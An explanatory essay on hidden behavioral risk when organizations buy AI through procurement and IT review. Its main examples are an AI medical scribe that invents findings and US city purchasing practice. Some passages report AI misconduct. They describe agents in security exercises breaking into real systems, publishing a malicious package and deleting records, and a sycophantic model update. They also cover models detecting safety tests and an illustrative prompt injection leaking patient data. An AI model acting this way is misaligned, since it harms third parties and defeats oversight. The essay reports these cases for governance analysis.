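# Does treating AI as an IT purchase hide behavioral and safety risks?

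## The claim, and the bodies that can review an AI system

Organizations usually buy artificial intelligence (AI) the way they buy any other software. A department asks for a product, a purchasing office compares vendors, the IT department checks that the product is secure, and somebody signs a contract. Governments call this process public procurement. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes US Senator Gary Peters, who put the share of federal agencies' AI tools bought from commercial vendors at over half in 2023. Critics argue that this process hides behavioral risk, which is the risk that a model's outputs or actions cause harm even though the software runs as designed. Defenders answer that a buyer has the most power over a vendor in the weeks before signing.

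Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model (a program that produces text by predicting likely next words) condenses it under the headings doctors use. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Most drafts are fine, but occasionally one includes a line such as "lungs clear on both sides" for a patient whose chest the doctor never listened to. The model added the line because notes for that kind of visit very often contain it. Nothing has broken, since the login and encryption worked and the note reached the right patient's record. If the doctor is tired and signs anyway, a colleague may later read the line and skip an examination the patient needed.

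NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the public health service in England, lists missing and incorrect information among the clinical hazards. It is less clear who should deal with them. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises staff whose workplace has no policy on scribes to talk to the relevant people, who may be in IT, clinical safety or information governance. These are separate offices with separate jobs. The clinician remains professionally responsible for whatever the scribe collects.

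### Who might review the scribe

The purchasing office compares vendors and handles the contract. Its checks, called procurement review, cover price, the vendor's qualifications, the legal terms and any requirements the hospital wrote down at the start. Much of the evidence comes from the vendor, in the form of a bid, a completed questionnaire or a vendor attestation, which is a signed statement that the product meets a requirement. The buyer accepts an attestation without independent proof. For the scribe, the office would want to know the price per clinician and who pays after a data breach. It can also ask about behavior. At UCI Health, an academic medical center in California, vendors must first fill in a long questionnaire on data privacy, algorithm transparency and potential bias, and data scientists and AI researchers vet the answers alongside IT staff, according to Becker's Hospital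 Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*.

IT review checks security, privacy, compatibility with existing systems and ease of use. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry coalition), gives a fairly standard list for security: encrypted patient data, access controls, vulnerability scans and a plan for breaches. AI has made such lists longer without changing their character much. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes leaks of training data and adversarial inference, in which an attacker queries a model to extract private information, among the cybersecurity risks that vendors leave unreported. The line about the lungs would pass all of these checks.

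A compliance office makes sure the organization obeys the law, which for a US hospital mainly means the rules of federal health programs such as Medicare. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) advises that the head of this office should monitor, audit and investigate, with access to patient and billing records and the authority to interview anyone in the organization. The advice applies to every health care organization, not only those already in trouble for violating program rules, according to Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). HHS OIG also wants the compliance officer kept separate from care delivery and billing, and it regards involvement in contracting as a potential conflict of interest. In the scribe case, the officer may well discover signed notes that describe examinations nobody performed, and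 even bills based on them, but because of this independence can only recommend action to the people who run the clinics and hold the contract.

An institutional review board (IRB) is the US committee that must approve research on human subjects. Under eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the federal rules for such research, an IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. It can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to subjects. Hospital officials can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one without the IRB's approval. These powers apply only to research, which the rules define as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A hospital that buys an AI scribe to help its doctors finish their notes sooner does not appear to be doing research. Counting the scribe's errors to improve the hospital's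 own notes is generally not research either, and US practice calls it quality improvement.

A clinical safety body is an office or named officer responsible for finding, recording and reducing hazards to patients. England has formalized this in two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the method. Staff go through the product function by function and ask "what if". They enter each hazard in a hazard log, with its possible effect on patients and the controls against it. An entry might read, "The note records an examination that did not happen." Staff then use the log to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe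 for release. Legal, financial and information governance risks fall outside the scope. For now, English health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, but the current versions date from 2018, and NHS England concedes in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address AI or ambient voice technology.

A dedicated AI committee brings several of these people together. UCI Health's includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders, and they see a proposal only after it has cleared the procurement questionnaire. At Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, every AI use must go through a structured review, whether the network bought the tool or built it. Mass General Brigham in Boston includes in its evaluations a small pilot where clinicians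 use the model and give feedback, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends validation before launch, explicit go/no-go thresholds and continuous monitoring afterwards.

Such a committee need not be new. Joint Commission and the coalition accept a governance structure that isn't a standalone team, and they encourage hospitals to monitor AI through their existing quality, safety and compliance offices. They want frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, but say tools that simply help with documentation "can be checked periodically". The scribe is nominally a documentation tool, so it would fall under the less frequent checks.

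The table below shows the usual position of each body. Hospitals differ, and AI committees differ most, because a committee has only the powers its hospital gives it. Local evaluation, in the last row, means testing a model on the organization's own data and in its own workflow.

| Body | What triggers its review | What it examines | Evidence it accepts | When it looks | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
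| Purchasing office | A request to buy or renew | Price, vendor qualifications, legal terms, stated requirements | Bids, questionnaires, vendor attestations | Before signature and at renewal | The contract |
| IT department | New software that needs network access or patient data | Security, privacy, compatibility, ease of use | Security documents, scans, access logs | Before connection, then at routine security checks | The connection to hospital systems |
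| Compliance office | A yearly risk assessment, an audit plan or a complaint | Breaches of law and of federal program rules | Patient and billing records, contracts, interviews | Mostly while the product is in use | Little directly; it recommends, and reports to the chief executive or board |
| IRB | Research on human subjects | Risks and benefits to subjects, consent, selection, privacy | Study plan, consent forms, reports of injuries | Before the study, then at least yearly for some studies | The study, though not ordinary use of the product |
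| Clinical safety body | Introduction, change or retirement of health software | Hazards to patients | The manufacturer's safety documents, hazard workshops, incident logs | Before launch and throughout use | The launch, if the hospital insists on a safety case first |
| AI committee | Whatever hospital policy names; in some hospitals, every AI use | Purpose, performance, bias, safety | Vendor test results, local evaluation, pilots | Before launch, and later if it has staff to monitor | Launch or continued use, if its charter gives it that power |

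### The claim in four premises

Mulligan and Bamberger made an early version of the claim, about government, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). They begin with COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used at sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. When a challenge to it reached the US Supreme Court, the federal government's lawyer conceded in a brief that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, and said it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about the use of gender, so it seems the vendor had decided. They trace this to a "procurement mindset" in which agencies treat a machine learning system as machinery for some well-defined function and buy it under rules meant to secure good prices, fair bidding and competition.

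Their worry was about policy choices buried in a design, which is some distance from a made-up line in a medical note. Nor did they want every technology purchase handled as policymaking, a limit that The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* (2020) also records. But the argument carries over to behavioral risk without much strain, and it needs four premises:

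1. The body that reviews a system fixes the questions, the evidence and the timing.
2. Procurement and IT reviews assume a product that does what its specification says.
3. Many serious AI failures are behavioral, appear in use and can change after the sale.
4. No other body catches what procurement and IT reviews leave out.

If all four hold, behavioral failures go unnoticed in organizations that treat AI as an IT purchase.

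Ordinary office experience makes it plausible that the body reviewing an AI system determines which questions get asked. A sponsored article on the American Hospital Association's website describes a hospital that was unsure whether patients' consent to a human scribe also covered an AI scribe, whose recordings would be stored on a vendor's servers. The hospital's ethics committee, which is distinct from an IRB, recommended telling patients and asking for their consent. It also proposed a dedicated AI governance group. The recommendation was a sensible answer about consent, but asking for consent doesn't prevent an AI scribe from recording a chest examination that never happened.

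The premise about specifications is easier to challenge. With ordinary software, buyers can learn most of what they need to know by testing it against a specification, because the same input will give the same result next month. A specification for a scribe might require a structured note within a minute of the end of the visit, and the note with the false line would meet it. But a hospital could also specify a maximum rate of invented findings and test for it. UCI Health's questionnaire already goes beyond price and security. The premise therefore describes a habit of purchasing offices, perhaps a strong one, that can change.

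Invented findings are only one kind of behavioral failure, and how many of the serious failures are behavioral is an empirical question. A tool's performance can also change after the sale because, as Joint Commission and the coalition point out, its input data can drift and its underlying algorithms may receive periodic updates. A hospital that tested the scribe in March may be running a different model in October under the same contract. Only post-deployment monitoring, meaning repeated checks of a system's outputs and effects once it is in use, would detect that change.

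The claim depends mostly on the premise that no other body catches the behavioral failures that purchasing and IT reviews miss. That premise covers every other office in a hospital, so a single clinical safety officer with a good incident log can make it false for that hospital. The doctor who reads each draft before signing it is also a check, though not a committee. Where the premise is false, only a weaker claim remains, which is that purchasing and IT reviews miss behavioral failures and someone else has to find them.

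### What "hides" can mean

The word "hide" in the claim covers three situations. In one, nobody looks for the risks. The purchasing office may never have asked about false findings, or there may have been no purchase. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports that Epic, a large US maker of electronic health records, has built AI into the clinical workflow at thousands of hospitals, most of which never had to make a deliberate decision about buying it. A review that starts with a purchase request would miss AI that arrives this way.

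Someone may also notice the failure without it changing the purchase decision. An evaluator at the vendor's demonstration notices the erroneous line about the lungs and writes it down, but the scoring sheet gives far more points for price than for accuracy, so the buyer still chooses the scribe.

Sometimes somebody sees the failure but cannot act on it. For example, doctors strike out the same false line every week and tell the clinical safety officer, who can only log it because the contract has three years left to run and no clause on accuracy.

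These situations call for different repairs. If nobody looks for a failure, the hospital needs a test. If the score sheet gives an error too little weight, the hospital needs a different score sheet or a minimum standard for accuracy. If the safety officer is powerless, the hospital needs to give that officer a say over the contract or over when to shut the system off. Strictly speaking, only a failure that nobody looked for went unnoticed. If an evaluator recorded an error and the committee outvoted them, that is evidence against the conclusion as worded, although the patient whose chest went unexamined is at the same risk either way.

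### Rival views

One rival view is that expertise and money matter more than where oversight sits. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a Viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, lists measures including tests on local data and regular bias audits, which require skilled people and a budget wherever oversight sits. Another view is that having many reviewing bodies blurs responsibility, because each can assume that another has done the checking. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, TechTarget reports, separate divisions assess vendors under a common framework. Its informatics chief defends this arrangement by arguing that bias in billing and bias in clinical interpretation need different assessments. The view most directly opposed to the claim is that purchasing is a buyer's strongest means of control. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "how AI enters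 government" and warns that procurement decisions lock in governance choices for years. On this view, a hospital that wants error limits or a right to leave needs to get them into the contract before it signs.

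## Behavioral risk and how it differs from security, privacy and software faults

Behavioral risk covers harm from a model whose software runs as designed, meaning that every component carries out the operations its makers built it for, whether or not they wanted the result. No engineer at a scribe company set out to produce the false line about the patient's lungs. The line came from patterns the model had learned in training, so a programmer can't find a mistake in the code and delete it.

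The scribe can fail in other ways too, and they call for different searches and different repairs.

| Fault | Example in the scribe | How staff would find it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A stranger logs in with a stolen password | Access logs, attempted break-ins by hired testers | Close the gap |
| Privacy | The vendor keeps recordings longer than patients agreed to | A review of the contract and of where the data goes | Delete the data, change the terms |
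| Software fault | Long notes lose their last paragraph | Run a long visit again and watch it fail again | Correct the code |
| Behavioral | A note describes an examination that never happened | Compare many notes with what people said in the room | Change the prompt, the model or the task, then count again |

Behavioral failures happen in some fraction of cases. When a software bug drops a paragraph from the notes of long visits, a programmer can check the fix by rerunning one long visit and confirming that the note is complete. But after an attempt to stop an AI system from inventing findings, one clean note is almost no evidence that the fix worked, because most notes were clean before. Someone has to read a large number of notes and count how many contain invented findings.

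### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a patient's letter to a hospital contains a line of invisible white text telling any AI that reads it to include another patient's details in its reply. A clerk pastes the letter into a chat tool that can search patient records. The tool complies, and the clerk forwards the reply without reading it closely. This is a security incident because an attacker caused it, and a privacy breach because the wrong person received the data. It is also a behavioral problem, because language models follow instructions they find in text, and this one treated the letter's instruction like the clerk's. Since the categories overlap, the useful question is who can reduce the risk. The IT department can block the tool's access to other patients' records, but someone has to test the model with many hidden instructions to learn how often it follows them.

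Outdated answers are a clearer example. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work that may involve patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general, notes that neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, so their knowledge was not current. VA has since reported that one of them now can. If dosing advice for a drug changed last spring, a tool without web search might give the old dose as confidently as any other answer. The risk is behavioral because nothing has malfunctioned, but a purchasing office could catch it by asking when the model's knowledge ends and whether it can look things up.

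Over-trust is harder to classify. Suppose a scribe writes 200 accurate notes and the doctor stops reading them. None of those notes harmed anybody, so over-trust on its own falls outside the definition, but it makes the next bad note more likely to cause harm. Roughly, the chance that a serious error gets into the record is the chance that the draft contains one multiplied by the chance that the doctor misses it. In an invented example, if 10% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss a fifth of those, 2% of signed notes are wrong. If a better model cuts the errors to 4% but doctors now miss three quarters of them, the share of wrong notes rises to 3%, although a hospital that measures only the model's accuracy would record an improvement.

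### Invented and missing information

Fabrication, where a model states something with no basis in its source, has occurred in tools that hospitals built with some care. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes software that drafts nurses' end-of-shift handover notes for several hospitals in Taiwan. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team rewrote the model's instructions to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm each note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarizing radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

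The most useful source on error rates is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes what the team believed was the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes up to that time. They had the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two reviewers went through each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. Either error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left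 uncorrected.

The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.5%) and rated 84 of them (44%) major. They also found 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.5% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and rated 286 of them (17%) major.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a single note. Major hallucinations affect 84 of 12,999 note sentences, about 0.65%. If each sentence carries that risk independently of the others, the chance that a 25-sentence note contains at least one is

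1 − (1 − 0.0065)^25 ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%. This covers major hallucinations of every type. Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations were fabrications. Another 56 were negations, in which the note denies something clinically relevant, as when a patient mentions an allergy and the note records none. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or supplied a cause that nobody had stated. If fabrications are major as often as the other types, the chance of a major fabrication in a 25-sentence note is nearer 7%.

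Omissions are measured against the transcript, which averaged 110 sentences. The reviewers found 286 major omissions in 450 notes, about 0.64 per note, and on the same assumption of independence 47% of notes would have at least one. So a note is more likely to be missing something important than to include something important that was made up, even though a given hallucination is more likely to be serious than a given omission. Omissions are probably also harder for a tired doctor to catch than, say, an invented chest examination, which the doctor can at least read on the screen.

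Independence means that an error in one sentence doesn't change the chance of an error in the next, which is almost certainly false here. A single experiment produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations from one eighteenth of the notes, and an early mistake about a patient's complaint may well carry over into the plan. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer notes, so 15% is more likely too high than too low for these 450 notes, though it would be much too low for a doctor using the worst prompt.

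The 1.5% averages results from good and bad prompts across 18 experiments, so it isn't the error rate of any product, either. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes, and another started from a deliberately flawed note. The best two configurations produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, which is a reason for some caution about the favorable results. They also cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. In their own comparison, clinicians produced slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions. A scribe with a real behavioral risk may therefore still be no worse than a doctor writing the notes.

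*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%. VA OIG cites the 1.47% figure in arguing that chat tools endanger patients, but VA's tools run on different prompts and could have a quite different error rate.

### Prompt wording and differences between patients

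Rewording a prompt can change the error rate as much as one might expect from switching products. In one of the early experiments by Asgari and colleagues, the prompt included a statement that every decision was life or death. A later version removed that statement, tightened the style rules and allowed the model to write "unknown" when the information wasn't in the transcript. Major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, but with numbers that small, the drop could be due to chance.

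In another change, the researchers had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Compared with the same early experiment, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, even though the new method sounded more careful. The team was counting errors, so it saw the harm and abandoned the idea. At VA, clinical staff write and share their own prompts for the chat tools, and VA OIG found that nobody centrally evaluates the prompts or the output. A hospital that buys a general-purpose chat tool is in this sense buying an unfinished product, because whoever writes the prompt decides part of how it behaves.

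Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 1% of notes for four fifths of a hospital's patients, and in 6% for the remaining fifth, whose accents were rare in the training recordings. The average is 2%, so a hospital that tests a random sample and looks only at the total will conclude that the product is good. Research on medical summarization gives little help here. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues, in which 87% of the studies processed only English text. A clinic with many patients who speak other languages would have to count the errors itself.

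### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent is a model that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. It can do harm before anybody reads its output. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

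In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

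The open connection was an ordinary IT fault, and Anthropic at first favored that kind of explanation. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, covering three of the cases, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two failings biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

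So a single incident can contain both an IT fault and a behavioral one. Isolating the exercise from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have changed how the model reasons, and the same tendency could show up in another task with real internet access.

How much this matters to a hospital is uncertain. The models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards included in the public versions, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also took sustained action against real people that went beyond their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. An incident in a hospital would presumably be less dramatic.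 For example, an agent told to clear a clinic's backlog by Friday might use a login approved by the IT department to cancel appointments that nobody wanted canceled.

### Change under an unchanged contract

A vendor can change a model after a buyer has tested it thoroughly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By that Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

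The cause was in training. Developers have the model write responses, score them on several measures called reward signals, and adjust the model to favor the kinds of responses that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

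OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had only these impressions to weigh against the favorable results, and it chose to release the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it did not expect users to notice much.

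A doctor might ask a chat tool whether a diagnosis is right and get a yes, but would have got a yes for a different diagnosis too. Security settings, price and contract terms could all have stayed the same that weekend. A buyer whose contract fixed the model version would not have received the update, but would have had to think of that clause beforehand.

The chatbot Tessa is an older case of a bigger change. Researchers built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The version they tested was rule-based and could give only answers that people had written in advance. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA as a free service.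 In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new answers.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a history of an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa eventually recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Maxwell acknowledged that this might sound harmless to a general listener. A check for factual accuracy could have passed the advice because it is fairly standard for dieting, but it was dangerous for Tessa's users. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving screenshots of the conversation.

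Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. On either account, the researchers' evidence came from an earlier version of the chatbot than the one NEDA's users were talking to. Warning signs had appeared by October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws attributed those lines to the prewritten script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written them. If Rauws is right, the scripted chatbot was less safe than its designers believed, and generative AI explains only part of what went wrong.

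### Why a test before purchase can mislead

Testing the model before signing helps, but a small test can easily miss a serious error. Suppose one note in 25 contains a major hallucination, as in one of the best configurations that Asgari and colleagues tried. A hospital that checks 25 notes has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.96^25 ≈ 0.36). If the error occurs in one note in 500, the same check has a 95% chance of missing it, and the hospital would have to check about 1,500 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large hospital might produce that many notes in a day or two. Finding no errors in 25 notes makes an error rate above about 11% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the rate is low.

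Test conditions also differ from conditions in use. Asgari and colleagues worked from finished transcripts of mock consultations, so speech recognition errors would not have counted against the notes. Real visits also have crying children and relatives who answer for the patient. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions or populations that supplied the development data. Models can perform much worse elsewhere, as hospitals learned from a widely used model for predicting sepsis. Developers with far greater resources have the same problem. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents, partly because the company had never run an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

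Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that some models can also tell when they are being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can do this and can also deceive could look harmless in a test and behave differently in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

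### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 was that many serious AI failures are behavioral, appear in use and can change after the sale. There is good evidence that behavioral failures can be serious. Reviewers judged that dozens of sentences in the notes studied by Asgari and colleagues could change a patient's care, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models affected real organizations. The evidence that many serious failures are behavioral is weaker, because the reviewers were judging possible harm in mock consultations, and none of these sources reports what share of all serious AI failures are behavioral rather than, say, breaches or outages.

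Common behavioral failures show up before a system is in use if someone compares its outputs with the truth. The team in Taiwan caught the invented temperatures during development, Ontario's tests of AI scribes found errors before doctors relied on the tools, and OpenAI's own testers had some sense of the problem with GPT-4o. Rare failures appear in use, as do those that depend on local patients, local prompts or a doctor who has stopped reading the output.

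GPT-4o and Tessa show that an AI system's behavior can change after the sale, but not how often a hospital's AI scribe will change. A narrower premise is safer, that some serious failures are behavioral, that a good test finds the common ones before purchase, and that finding the rest requires someone to keep counting failures after purchase.

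## What purchasing and IT reviews ask

A US city that wants a chatbot for its residents has to buy it under the same rules as pencils and school buses, and many of those rules are decades old. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) asked city employees to describe such a purchase step by step. Their answers are the best evidence on what reviewers ask about AI.

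### From a stated need to a signed contract

A city department begins by stating what it needs. For a large purchase, the city then publishes a request for proposals, describing the need and inviting vendors to explain how they would meet it. City employees score the written proposals. In one city, ten evaluators each gave every vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as "Qualifications of the project team" and "Project plan." They then met to compare scores and pick three vendors for a live demonstration.

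Once the city has chosen a vendor, they agree on a contract, usually based on one side's standard template. At a minimum, the contract sets a price and a duration. All seven cities in the study had their own templates for IT purchases, with terms on matters such as data security and data ownership. Some also negotiated over who pays if somebody sues the city for bias. In some cities, the council must approve the contract. Someone then has to manage it, which includes getting staff trained, contacting the vendor when something breaks and deciding whether to renew. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

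A city could ask about wrong answers at any of these steps, but their order makes this harder because vendors kept their systems behind a paywall, so the cities had to sign before they could use them. A demonstration is a weak substitute for using the system, because the vendor can choose questions that the system answers well. A buyer can avoid this problem by making a test part of the bidding, as Ontario did with AI scribes. The cities in the study often didn't renegotiate contracts, and three employees regretted terms they had agreed to before a system caused harm.

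### What the security and privacy documents establish

During the purchase, IT and privacy staff usually collect documents about the vendor and the product. Three common ones are the SOC 2 report, the threat risk assessment and the privacy impact assessment.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, for example by checking that people who left the company lost their access. This is much better evidence than a vendor attestation because an outsider has done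 the checking, but it is evidence about how the company runs its service. A scribe vendor could have a clean Type 2 report even if its model adds chest examinations that never took place to one note in 25. Processing integrity concerns complete and accurate processing, but in practice the auditors test the controls that the vendor has described. If the vendor has no control for invented findings, the auditors don't test for them.

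A threat risk assessment, a name used mostly in Canada, starts from what the organization wants to protect, such as patient records. Assessors list what could damage it, estimate how likely and how serious each event is, and choose safeguards. The usual threats are attackers, careless insiders and outages. An assessor could add "the model invents a finding" to the list, but a security specialist is unlikely to think of it and would need test results to estimate how often it happens.

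A privacy impact assessment records what personal information an organization collects, under what authority, who can see it and how long the organization keeps it. Of the three documents, it comes closest to covering behavioral risk, because many privacy laws require personal information to be accurate, and a made-up examination is a false statement about a named patient. An assessor who took that requirement seriously would ask for an error rate, but another might accept a procedure that lets patients request corrections, which does little for patients who never read the note.

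Public registers of AI tools can have the same gap. New York City agencies must disclose their algorithmic tools each year, listing each tool's purpose, data and vendor. The mayor's outreach staff used a commercial database to find residents who might qualify for benefits. Its entry in City of New York's *Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024) describes both the training data and the input data as part of the vendor's proprietary processes. The city's public hospitals, by contrast, explained how they had validated a risk score they built themselves. An agency could evidently complete the form without knowing what data its vendor's model was trained on.

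### What reviewers asked in seven cities

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Eleven worked in IT departments, five in innovation offices, two in management and budget, and one in human resources. The researchers began with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three others, and then asked those people for more names. Snowball sampling, as this method is called, helps when officials are wary of strangers, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. Ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than half a million people, and the researchers think most local governments differ from their sample.

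In many of the cities, IT review was the only review that applied to AI. The study gives no count, but three of the seven cities had already set up a separate AI review, so "many" presumably means four at most. IT review was also not always compulsory. One city required every employee to open a ticket with IT before buying software, but in another the police and other departments could buy technology without consulting IT.

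Reviewers usually considered security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with the city's other systems. They did not typically ask whether a product worked as claimed, whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, or whether the city's data resembled the vendor's training data. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to experience with ordinary software, which reviewers often assume to be "programmed correctly" for its purpose. One participant's team had recently bought an AI chatbot service without considering hallucinations, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Vendors generally did not volunteer basic information about their systems.

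This is direct evidence for premise 2, that procurement and IT reviews assume a product does what its specification says. It comes from the people who ran the reviews, who had little reason to make themselves look careless. But the chatbot case is a single anecdote, and the study doesn't report whether the chatbot later gave anyone a wrong answer.

Asking vendors about performance did not always help either. A privacy manager described asking for figures such as R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, and then not knowing whether the answer was good. No one had told the department what level of error was acceptable. Other vendors refused to answer. Three participants had asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as demographic group, and had not received them.

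Checks after purchase were patchy. Four participants had evaluated systems themselves, and one department had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them. Seven thought monitoring performance was the vendor's job. The vendor knows the product best, but has an obvious reason not to report that it is getting worse.

### How AI arrives without a review

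This applies only to AI that somebody submits for review. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches city staff by other routes. Their interviews with 19 people can't establish what share of AI bypasses review, but they show how those routes work.

| Route | How it works | What it bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold | Staff may buy anything below a set amount at their own discretion, often with a city purchasing card | Competitive bids, usually contract negotiation, and in some cities IT review |
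| Free tool | An employee opens an account and accepts the vendor's terms | Often everything, since there is no payment to trace |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university gives the system away | Bidding; in some cities, the purchasing office altogether |
| Borrowed contract | The city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated | A fresh request for proposals and often any new terms |
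| Added feature | A vendor adds AI to software the city already uses | The original review, which took place before the feature existed |

The size of these gaps depends on each city's rules. One large city sent even donations through a central review, because a gift still comes with a contract and a description of the work. In another, an IT director said the city had few ways to see what departments were buying below a certain amount. The best-known donation is probably Palantir's gift of predictive policing software to New Orleans.

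AI is hardest to keep out when vendors add it to software a city already uses. Six participants described trouble switching off AI features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. It could switch to another video call provider, but a city can't replace its payroll or records system that easily.

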